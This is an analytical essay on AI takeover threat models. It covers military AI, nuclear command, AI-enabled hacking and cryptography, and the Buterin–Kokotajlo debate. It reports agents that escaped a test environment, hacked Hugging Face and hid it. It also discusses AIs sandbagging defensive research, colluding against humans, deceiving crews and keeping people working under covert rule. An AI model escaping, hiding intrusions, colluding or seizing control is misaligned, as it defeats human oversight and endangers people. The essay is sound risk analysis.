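In 2026, a dispute over who may set limits on military AI reached the US courts. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used its model.

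In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei told officials that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't questioning the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

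The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in how the military fights. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, explains that this label allows the government to exclude a company from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage.

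Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models the military was using. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. It still argued only that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to believe, partly because the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with the company immediately after blacklisting it.

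On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the parallel case. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s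 Case Next?*

Neither side based its case on the risk of an AI takeover, but the dispute is relevant because it concerns who can refuse orders once machines replace soldiers. Anthropic's conditions worked a little like a soldier's refusal, but came from the supplier. The Pentagon had a sound reason for wanting to avoid this, because a company that could secretly change an army's software would itself be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse include people at the companies that build automated forces among those who might seize them. Lin found that Anthropic did not have the access needed to make such changes.

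Anthropic also cited the unpredictability of AI models as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At the hearing, Katsas and another judge raised the same unpredictability as a reason the government might consider the company's product a risk. If armies respond by demanding models that never refuse an order, their weapons will be more dependable in ordinary use, but they will also obey any human or AI that gains the power to give the orders.

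### Nuclear command

States have been clearest about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to this in 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements, and no inspector checks whether the countries keep to them.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why the human decision matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall how the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov persuaded his submarine's captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo when the captain wrongly believed that war had begun. But even if people keep the final decision, they could still depend on AI for the information behind it, and its advice could then weaken the safeguards that reassured RAND.

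Amodei is concerned that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with very powerful AI. He suggests that such AI might be able to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks that a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed justified. He concedes that the deterrent may still work.

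Aguirre worries that autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. An autonomous weapon that fights other autonomous weapons has to be hard for the enemy to predict, which also makes it hard for its own side to predict. Such weapons would react to one another too quickly for people to step in. Aguirre estimates that if they raised the probability of nuclear war by a tenth, the expected death toll would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

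The sceptic doubted that the increase would be so large, arguing that incidents are less likely to escalate if fewer people die at the start. The sceptic estimated that automation could save about 650,000 lives over three decades if it cut deaths in wars involving states by a quarter, but accepted that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of these direct effects. War games with language models, discussed below, offer some evidence of how AI advisers might behave in a crisis.

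The pressure for speed that could cause an accidental war between states also gives each side a reason to hand more decisions to machines. Such a war wouldn't be an AI takeover, but handing over those decisions would make a later takeover easier.

### What an automated army would still need

Small drones have to recharge, larger ones need fuel, and all of them break. People load the weapons, replace parts and move equipment. If an army automated only the fighting, its mechanics and drivers would keep some of the soldiers' power to refuse orders. They could prevent the next attack, though not stop one already under way. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", but they expect robots to take over such work eventually.

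Most tanks, ships and aircraft still have human crews. An AI in command could give these crews false orders, but some would question an order to attack their own government, and the deception might not last long.

Armed forces also use equipment from many manufacturers and several decades, much of which was never designed to work together. An AI that controlled one drone fleet wouldn't automatically control the artillery, let alone another country's army. Their AI comes from several suppliers too. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A single misaligned model would control only part of the force, unless models from different companies cooperated. But armies are trying to remove the barriers between their systems, because they fight better when the systems can share information and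 orders. This is largely a matter of software, so the protection these barriers provide may disappear long before robots can repair the equipment.

The invented four-step example from earlier gives a sense of how much these limits matter. In that example, a weapon raised an AI's chance of taking over from 0.005 to 0.04. An AI that already commanded an automated force would have less need to escape, so suppose that its chance at the first step rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Its overall chance becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.1. Now suppose that its dependence on human mechanics and suppliers reduces its chance of keeping control afterwards from 0.5 to 0.1. The overall chance falls to 0.02, which is a fifth of what it would be without the dependence but still four times the original 0.005.

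## AI-enabled hacking

Hacking mostly gives the hacker access to other people's property, such as money, computers, information and machines. An AI starts with none of these, so access could be more useful to it than the power to destroy. Hacking is also the only one of the three technologies that an AI could use from start to finish without a laboratory, a factory or physical labor.

Hacking could help an AI at several steps of a takeover. In the invented four-step example, the weapon improved only the AI's chance of overcoming armed resistance. Suppose that better hacking raises its chance of escape from 0.2 to 0.4, of gathering resources from 0.5 to 0.8, and of obtaining the weapon from 0.01 to 0.1. If a failed attempt to get the weapon does not set the AI back, its overall chance of success rises about fivefold, from 0.0054 to 0.027. Most of this increase comes from the better odds of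 escaping and gathering resources, which together multiply the overall chance by 3.2. The better odds of obtaining the weapon multiply it by only 1.6.

An AI with no interest in power might also hack a computer because doing so would help it finish an ordinary task, whereas a pathogen is useless for almost any such task. This AI would have no reason to go on to a takeover, but its hacking could create an opening for others. People would also find it harder to tell whether an intrusion was dangerous or the work of an AI that was only overzealous about its task.

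An AI could easily lose what it gained by hacking. Owners can disconnect their computers, and banks can freeze accounts. Running many copies of an advanced model takes a lot of specialised hardware, most of it in data centres whose operators would probably notice unauthorised use. To keep its gains, an AI would have to stay hidden or spread faster than people could respond.

### What AI models could do by late 2026

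AI models have become much better at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to give only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

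Both reports come from developers rather than independent evaluators. A test of finding flaws in code also leaves out much of what a real intrusion involves, such as avoiding detection and coping with defenders who fight back. Real intrusions provide some evidence about these skills.

In the best-known cases of AI-enabled hacking in 2025, people directed the AI. Anthropic warned in August that AI was enabling cybercrime, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In November, the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. The campaign was a case of misuse because people chose the targets.

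The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was different because nobody had told the models to attack the company. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) describes findings by METR and Redwood Research that about 700 agents then hacked Hugging Face to complete their test and tried to hide what they had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

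The agents exchanged thousands of messages while coordinating the attack. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that many AIs could work together, although these agents all came from one developer and shared a narrow task. The agents' attempt to hide matters at least as much as the break-in, because people can't stop an intrusion they haven't noticed.

The Anthropic and Meta incidents show less about escape, because people had given the models internet access, deliberately or by mistake. In September, Google disclosed another case, in which its Gemini model breached three companies during a security test, according to the news site The Record. Developers had switched off safeguards in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, so those incidents are good evidence of what models can do without some of their usual restraints, but weaker evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary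 use.

Experts disagree about where this leads. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time prompt a swarm to attack hospitals. Responding to such fears, Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said that existential risk gets far more media attention than its likelihood deserves. Predictions of serious but lesser attacks are more widely shared. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of them sell security products, so they stand to gain from the warning. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has less to gain, expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber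 chief* partly blames organisations that bought cheap technology and left old weaknesses in place.

### More flaws found, few of them exploited

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, which is a large part of why the number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A second count gives 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to searches with AI.

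Many of the flaws had been there for years, so these numbers don't mean that software has suddenly become twice as dangerous. Finding the flaws also makes it possible to repair them.

Attackers also ignore most vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck estimates that the share they exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Flaws discovered with AI seem no more useful to them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck put the exploited share of those flaws at 1% in July, and that a VulnCheck researcher concluded AI was so far helping research more than exploitation.

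However, if the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total doubles, they are exploiting about twice as many. At 1.4%, the number would have risen from roughly 670 in 2025 to 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google uses a much narrower count but also found an increase. Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

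The share is hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not calculate one, because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations file them. If many of the additional flaws are minor, the share could look steady even while attackers became more likely to exploit the serious ones. Attackers have also had less time to exploit newly discovered flaws.

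The bigger problem with using these figures to assess the risk of an AI takeover is that they include only attacks that someone noticed. In addition, most known attackers are people, who want money or secrets and have no use for most flaws. An AI trying to escape or spread would need only a few flaws in the right places, so a low average is weak evidence about whether it could find them.

### Why the speed of repair matters

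An attacker can use a software flaw from the moment they learn of it until the software's users install a fix. Suppose a defender's AI finds a flaw 20 days before an attacker's AI does. If everyone installs a fix within ten days of the defender's discovery, the attacker is too late. If that takes 90 days, the attacker can use the flaw for 70. The defender's better AI keeps the attacker from using the flaw only if everyone installs the fix within 20 days.

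Finding a flaw can even make users who are slow to patch less safe, because announcing a repair also tells attackers that the flaw exists. Google's researchers think attackers may be finding it easier to use AI on flaws that are already public than to discover new ones. Greig describes a case from February 2026 in which an AI agent found a serious flaw. Attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that owners typically take three months to patch exploited flaws, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine, which also published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

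That report concerns Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to help partners find and repair flaws in important software. By 2 November, the project had produced 37,966 findings, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries from the ledger's list, which left 5,276. Only 217 of these were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the other 193.

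The gap between findings and fixes is growing. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes between early September and early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck considers this a failure of the project, but the ledger probably makes repair look slower than it is. It covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) points out that the ledger therefore omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also rarely updates it. VulnCheck traced 442 officially recorded flaws to the company, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were several times the ledger's count, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects would still be unfixed.

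Part of the delay comes from checking whether the flaws are real. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, and it said the bottleneck was human capacity. It has since begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains a widely used open-source program, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had looked into, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, Poireault writes.

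AI could take over more of the repair work, but it has been less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely succeeded, often blocking only some of the ways to exploit a flaw or changing how the software behaved. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about simpler repairs, and developers have released stronger models since. But repair does seem harder, because an attacker needs only one way to exploit a flaw, while a repair has to block all of them and leave everything else working.

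The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same two months. VulnCheck explains that the longer a finding sits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. That is good when the other person is a defender, but it also suggests that separate searches often find the same flaws, so attackers with similar tools could be finding them too.

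### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep information secret and to check who sent it. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, private calls and electrical grids. A mistake in one program affects only its users, but a weakness in the mathematics can affect every product that relies on it, however carefully the makers wrote the code.

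On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

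Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, also said there was "no immediate threat", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. On 3 December he confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it and that people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

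Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They agreed that the public faced no immediate threat and said the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how much easier an attack has become. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

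Other organisations may take much longer. Britain has kept its target of moving its highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030, although Whitehouse said that this encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic.

In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that this was an ideal moment for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and AI could help test the new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. Nothing published so far suggests that AI will do this. However, in the same week as the official warnings, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the new standards.

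In this case, the defenders found the weaknesses first, told the government and kept the details secret. Secrecy works against human attackers, at least until another laboratory makes the same discovery, and two have already done so separately. It works less well against a misaligned AI, which might find such a weakness by itself and not report it. There is no sign that any model did this here.

### From computers to weapons

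Taking control of a missile would be much harder than breaking into a company's servers, partly because armed forces generally keep their most dangerous weapons on networks separate from the internet. Intrusion is still possible. State hackers have damaged equipment on a network with no internet connection, although this took years of preparation and probably some human help.

The effectiveness of physical safeguards depends less on the attacker's skill. If someone has to turn a key, load a warhead or fit a missing part, hacking alone can't do it, and the AI would have to deceive or recruit that person. Requiring a human to confirm each attack is weaker protection, because the human relies on what a screen shows, and a hacker might be able to change that. These protections weaken as armies connect their weapons to networks and need fewer people to operate them.

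Commanding a weapon is harder than disabling it. An AI that wanted to use a captured drone fleet would have to give orders the drones accepted, keep the drones working and lock out their owners for as long as the fighting lasted. To disable the fleet, it might need to cause only one serious failure. Hacking therefore seems more likely to deprive people of their weapons than to give those weapons to an AI. This could still help the AI, and Karnofsky lists disabling most other people's equipment as one route to victory.

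Even very destructive hacking might leave the most powerful weapons in human hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, and classes it as "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The paper is concerned with rivalry between states, however, and the threat of retaliation would deter an AI less, because it would have no cities or government to lose and, with copies in many countries, would offer no obvious target. But an AI that depended on the same power grid as its victims would also harm itself by destroying it.

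None of the intrusions described above reached a weapon. Public evidence doesn't show how well military networks would withstand attacks by current models, since armed forces keep the results of their security tests secret. Officials also haven't said whether the weakened cryptography protects any weapons, though the NSA's advice suggests that some sensitive government networks use it.

Expert opinion can't fill the gap either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who on average gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The category covers hacking, acquiring weapons and AIs that spread copies of themselves, but also persuasion and deception, and it includes harm caused by people as well as by misaligned AI. More than a million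 deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would a cyberattack that cost over $100 billion without putting an AI in control of anything.

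## Why the power to destroy is not the power to rule

An AI that cut off a country's electricity for a month would do enormous damage but might not gain control of the country. To rule it, the AI would have to keep the power on, get people or machines to carry out its orders, and fend off everyone who tried to remove it, perhaps for decades. In the invented four-step example, the weapon helped the AI overcome armed resistance but not keep control afterwards.

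Even a very intelligent AI might find it hard to rule. The political scientist James Fearon gives one reason in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). When AI solves a well-defined technical problem, the answer can lead almost immediately to a new drug or vaccine, but many other problems require large numbers of people to change what they do every day. For example, even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it and an army to adopt it, which takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't share everything they know. Fearon thinks greater intelligence can't remove these limits, just as it can't make anything travel faster than light. An AI could avoid many of these problems if it had obedient robots instead of relying on people.

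### Who would keep the power on?

AI runs on chips in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people supply nearly all of this. If a weapon killed or scattered the people who run the power stations, electricity grids could fail within days. Trade would stop, spare parts would run out, and the AI's data centres would soon shut down. On this view, the hard part of a takeover is automating so much of the economy that the AI no longer needs people, rather than killing them. That automation takes time and is difficult to hide.

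The objection applies to motive as well as ability. An AI slightly smarter than people, but without capable robots, would have good reasons not to release a pathogen, because the dead would include workers who kept it running and the survivors could switch it off. If so, we may have a few fairly safe years between the first such AIs and the mass production of capable robots.

One reply is that an AI wouldn't have to save the whole grid. It could prepare a single data centre with its own power supply and a stock of parts, and start again from there. The more solar panels and automated equipment people install, the easier this becomes.

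In an extreme version of this reply, imagine that every human disappears, leaving one AI as clever as a great scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips can last for decades. The robots could collect more of both from empty homes and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the AI. Eventually the copies might build their own chip industry, which could be much simpler than today's because it wouldn't need to be fast or cheap. Some sceptics accept that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild this way, though slowly.

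However, the example assumes that an AI could run on one chip beside a solar panel, while today's leading models run in large data centres. It also assumes that the robots can repair each other and that no survivors are around to smash the panels. Little is known about how long an AI would need to become self-sufficient after wrecking civilisation, and guesses range from months to thousands of years.

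An AI could also keep people alive and have them do the work. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, and many might not know who they were working for. An AI's dependence on people is therefore a strong reason to doubt that it would wreck society, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would quietly take charge. Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, by using his position in the Communist Party to make and break alliances and take over a state that others had built. Someone who is sceptical about the role of weapons can still expect an AI takeover, but one more like Stalin's rise than a war of extermination.

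Finally, some AIs might not care whether they survived. An AI that wanted only some immediate result might be willing to destroy the power stations it relied on, but it wouldn't end up ruling anyone if it did. In Sotala's terms, it could have a major strategic advantage without a decisive one.

### Extinction and loss of control are different tests

In 2025, RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and counted only the death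 of every human being as extinction.

The team looked at three threats. For nuclear war, they assumed an AI could launch every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. They concluded that some people would most likely survive even this. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but one that would be hard to carry out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but that far more potent greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet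 uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

Vermeer thinks it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. He says it would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without people after society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any of these four conditions. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly create an AI that met them all, perhaps by accident.

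A superintelligent AI might not use any of the three threats the team chose, so the difficulty of those three doesn't prove that every route is difficult. But if we assume the AI could have any power we can imagine, no study could count as evidence against the danger. Fearon makes this point about AI and war. He writes that if we let ourselves imagine any ability that physics permits, we can invent endless threats and no protection against them.

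Extinction is different from loss of control, and conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered soon afterwards. The bombing didn't achieve this by itself, because Germany already had troops deep inside the country. An AI without an army would be unlikely to get the same result. But the example shows that organised resistance can end after relatively few deaths.

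An AI seeking control wouldn't have to meet all four of RAND's conditions for extinction. It would need to want power rather than extinction, and it would still need access to physical systems and a way to hide its actions or recruit helpers. But it wouldn't need to survive without people, because they could keep running the power stations under its rule. Axios's list of improvements that would bring loss of control closer includes long-term planning, hiding actions and evading oversight, access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, but not self-sufficiency.

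The study's reassuring result on nuclear war therefore offers little reassurance about takeover. A war could leave billions of people alive but no government able to resist an AI. An AI firmly in control could also take centuries to kill people, whereas the study's scenarios have to work against a population that is still free to hide and fight back. On the other hand, an AI that wants people to work for it has to keep them fed and stop them from rebelling, which an AI trying to cause extinction doesn't have to do.

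### Defenders would have AI too

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected to this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepted for the sake of argument that superhuman AI would arrive that quickly, but he found it implausible that the leading AI would gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stayed roughly where they are now.

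The story itself includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in people's buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting their immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5).

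Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring this down to about one or fewer, roughly the point at which an outbreak stops growing. But Buterin's overall range for the reduction is 10- to 20-fold, and at the lower end measles would still spread. His figures also depend on nearly everyone having the protection. He admits that a war fought with biological weapons would be extremely dangerous whatever people did.

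His argument doesn't require people to win outright, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The formula for motive supports him, since defences that lower an AI's chance of success deter it more when it has more to lose. With the earlier numbers, an AI whose satisfaction was 10 needed an ambition of about 36 at a 90% chance of success and 80 at 50%. If the AI's existing influence raises its satisfaction to 100, the same drop in its chances raises the threshold from about 136 to 260.

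Buterin says this depends on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. Third, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks people could meet the third condition if they had their own AIs to help them spot manipulation, and that giving such AIs to politicians, officials and programmers might be enough.

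He is also unusually optimistic about defending against hacking. Once developers have AIs that are good enough at finding flaws, he expects them to find the flaws before they release a program. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes. This is a good answer to the scenario, but software that secure would come only at the end of a long process, and the backlog of unrepaired flaws in late 2026 shows how vulnerable people could be until then.

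Kokotajlo's main reply was that the defenders' AIs might be misaligned too. He pointed out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the ending Buterin criticised, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody can supply people with loyal assistants. The AI researcher Abram Demski added in the same discussion that people would get their defensive technology from AI. The AIs could fail to invent a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Having more companies build AI might not help much, since they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

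Another commenter, Tom Davidson, thought an AI that held back in this way would risk exposing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that people can rarely tell bad faith from ordinary disagreement, and that an AI could energetically pursue many worthwhile projects while avoiding the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden answered that if everyone at the company pressed for good defences, it would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior staff were suspicious.

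They also disagreed about how far the defenders' AI could safely lag behind the leading AI. Kokotajlo accepted that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan of attack, but feared that an AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the lead, though he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, because even the leading AI would need years to build physical infrastructure.

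Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubted that people would build the defences in time. He observed that some chatbots had fed their users' delusions before anyone had built an AI to talk people out of them.

Most of these replies assume an AI, or an alliance of AIs, that is already far ahead of everyone else. They give less support to the claim that weapons would let a weaker AI take over, because such an AI is unlikely to control all its rivals or be the only source of new defences. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger against that claim than against takeover in general. Its weak point is timing, because people have not yet installed most of the protection he describes.

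### Would the AIs stay on opposite sides?

Whether an AI that attacks people succeeds depends on how capable it is compared with the AIs defending them. If a thousand equally capable, trustworthy AIs are ready to stop it, greater capability doesn't help the attacker, because the thousand improve too.

Specialisation might keep that gap small. Clever people tend to be better than average at many things, yet no one is among the best in the world at strategy, persuasion, engineering, hacking and management at once. If AIs are similar, the best hacker and the best strategist may be different systems with different owners, and no single AI will be able to dominate. But general-purpose models have so far tended to improve at many tasks together. Companies also want an AI that can run a large business, which takes many of the same skills as running a country.

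Karnofsky, however, worried that the AIs would side with one another against people. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to have the ability and the motive to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter was less sure, because people might offer one of three AIs 80% of everything to defend humanity against the other two, while an equal split among the AIs would give it only a third.

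Such an offer is attractive only if each side expects the other to keep it. People could not easily check a superintelligent AI's intentions, and one participant argued that it would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of so much. But distrust could also divide the AIs, because each would have to trust the others not to seize everything after the victory. If only one of them controlled a weapon, the others would find it harder to trust that AI.

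### Nuclear weapons in human hands

In his chapter, Fearon asks whether an AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He explains that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Before the nuclear age, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power.

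To remove this protection, a country with advanced AI would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole plan. As an invented example, suppose the attacker had to destroy 100 launchers and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and one surviving launcher could be enough to destroy a city. Without a full rehearsal, the attacker also wouldn't know whether the 99% was right.

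The defender can also respond by using decoys, moving its weapons, disconnecting their controls from outside networks and making some decisions by coin toss. An AI could not predict the toss because it has no way to get the information it would need. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge, but he considers such power fanciful.

His argument is about states that use AI, and he says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. Retaliation may not deter such an AI, but the obstacle to conquest would remain. An AI that took over one nuclear-armed country could not safely invade the other eight, however good its drones were. But that country's nuclear weapons would make the AI very hard for anyone else to remove, and they might discourage other countries from acting against it while it was still consolidating its power.

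Nuclear weapons don't protect against subversion. Fearon is more worried that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups and help people spread propaganda. He doubts that even a very advanced AI could make a large majority believe whatever it wanted them to. He thinks the likelier result is more distrust and division, which would make a society less able to defend itself but also harder for an AI to govern.

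False beliefs about AI could be dangerous too. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. A government that wrongly thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike first. Millions could then die without any AI gaining control of anything.

### Failed attacks as warnings

An AI that wants to take over but can't may try anyway and fail. People would then have a warning and could tighten security, watch other AIs more closely and spend more on making them safe, so the next attempt would be harder and perhaps less likely. If these improvements outpaced the growth in AI's abilities, AIs might never be able to take over.

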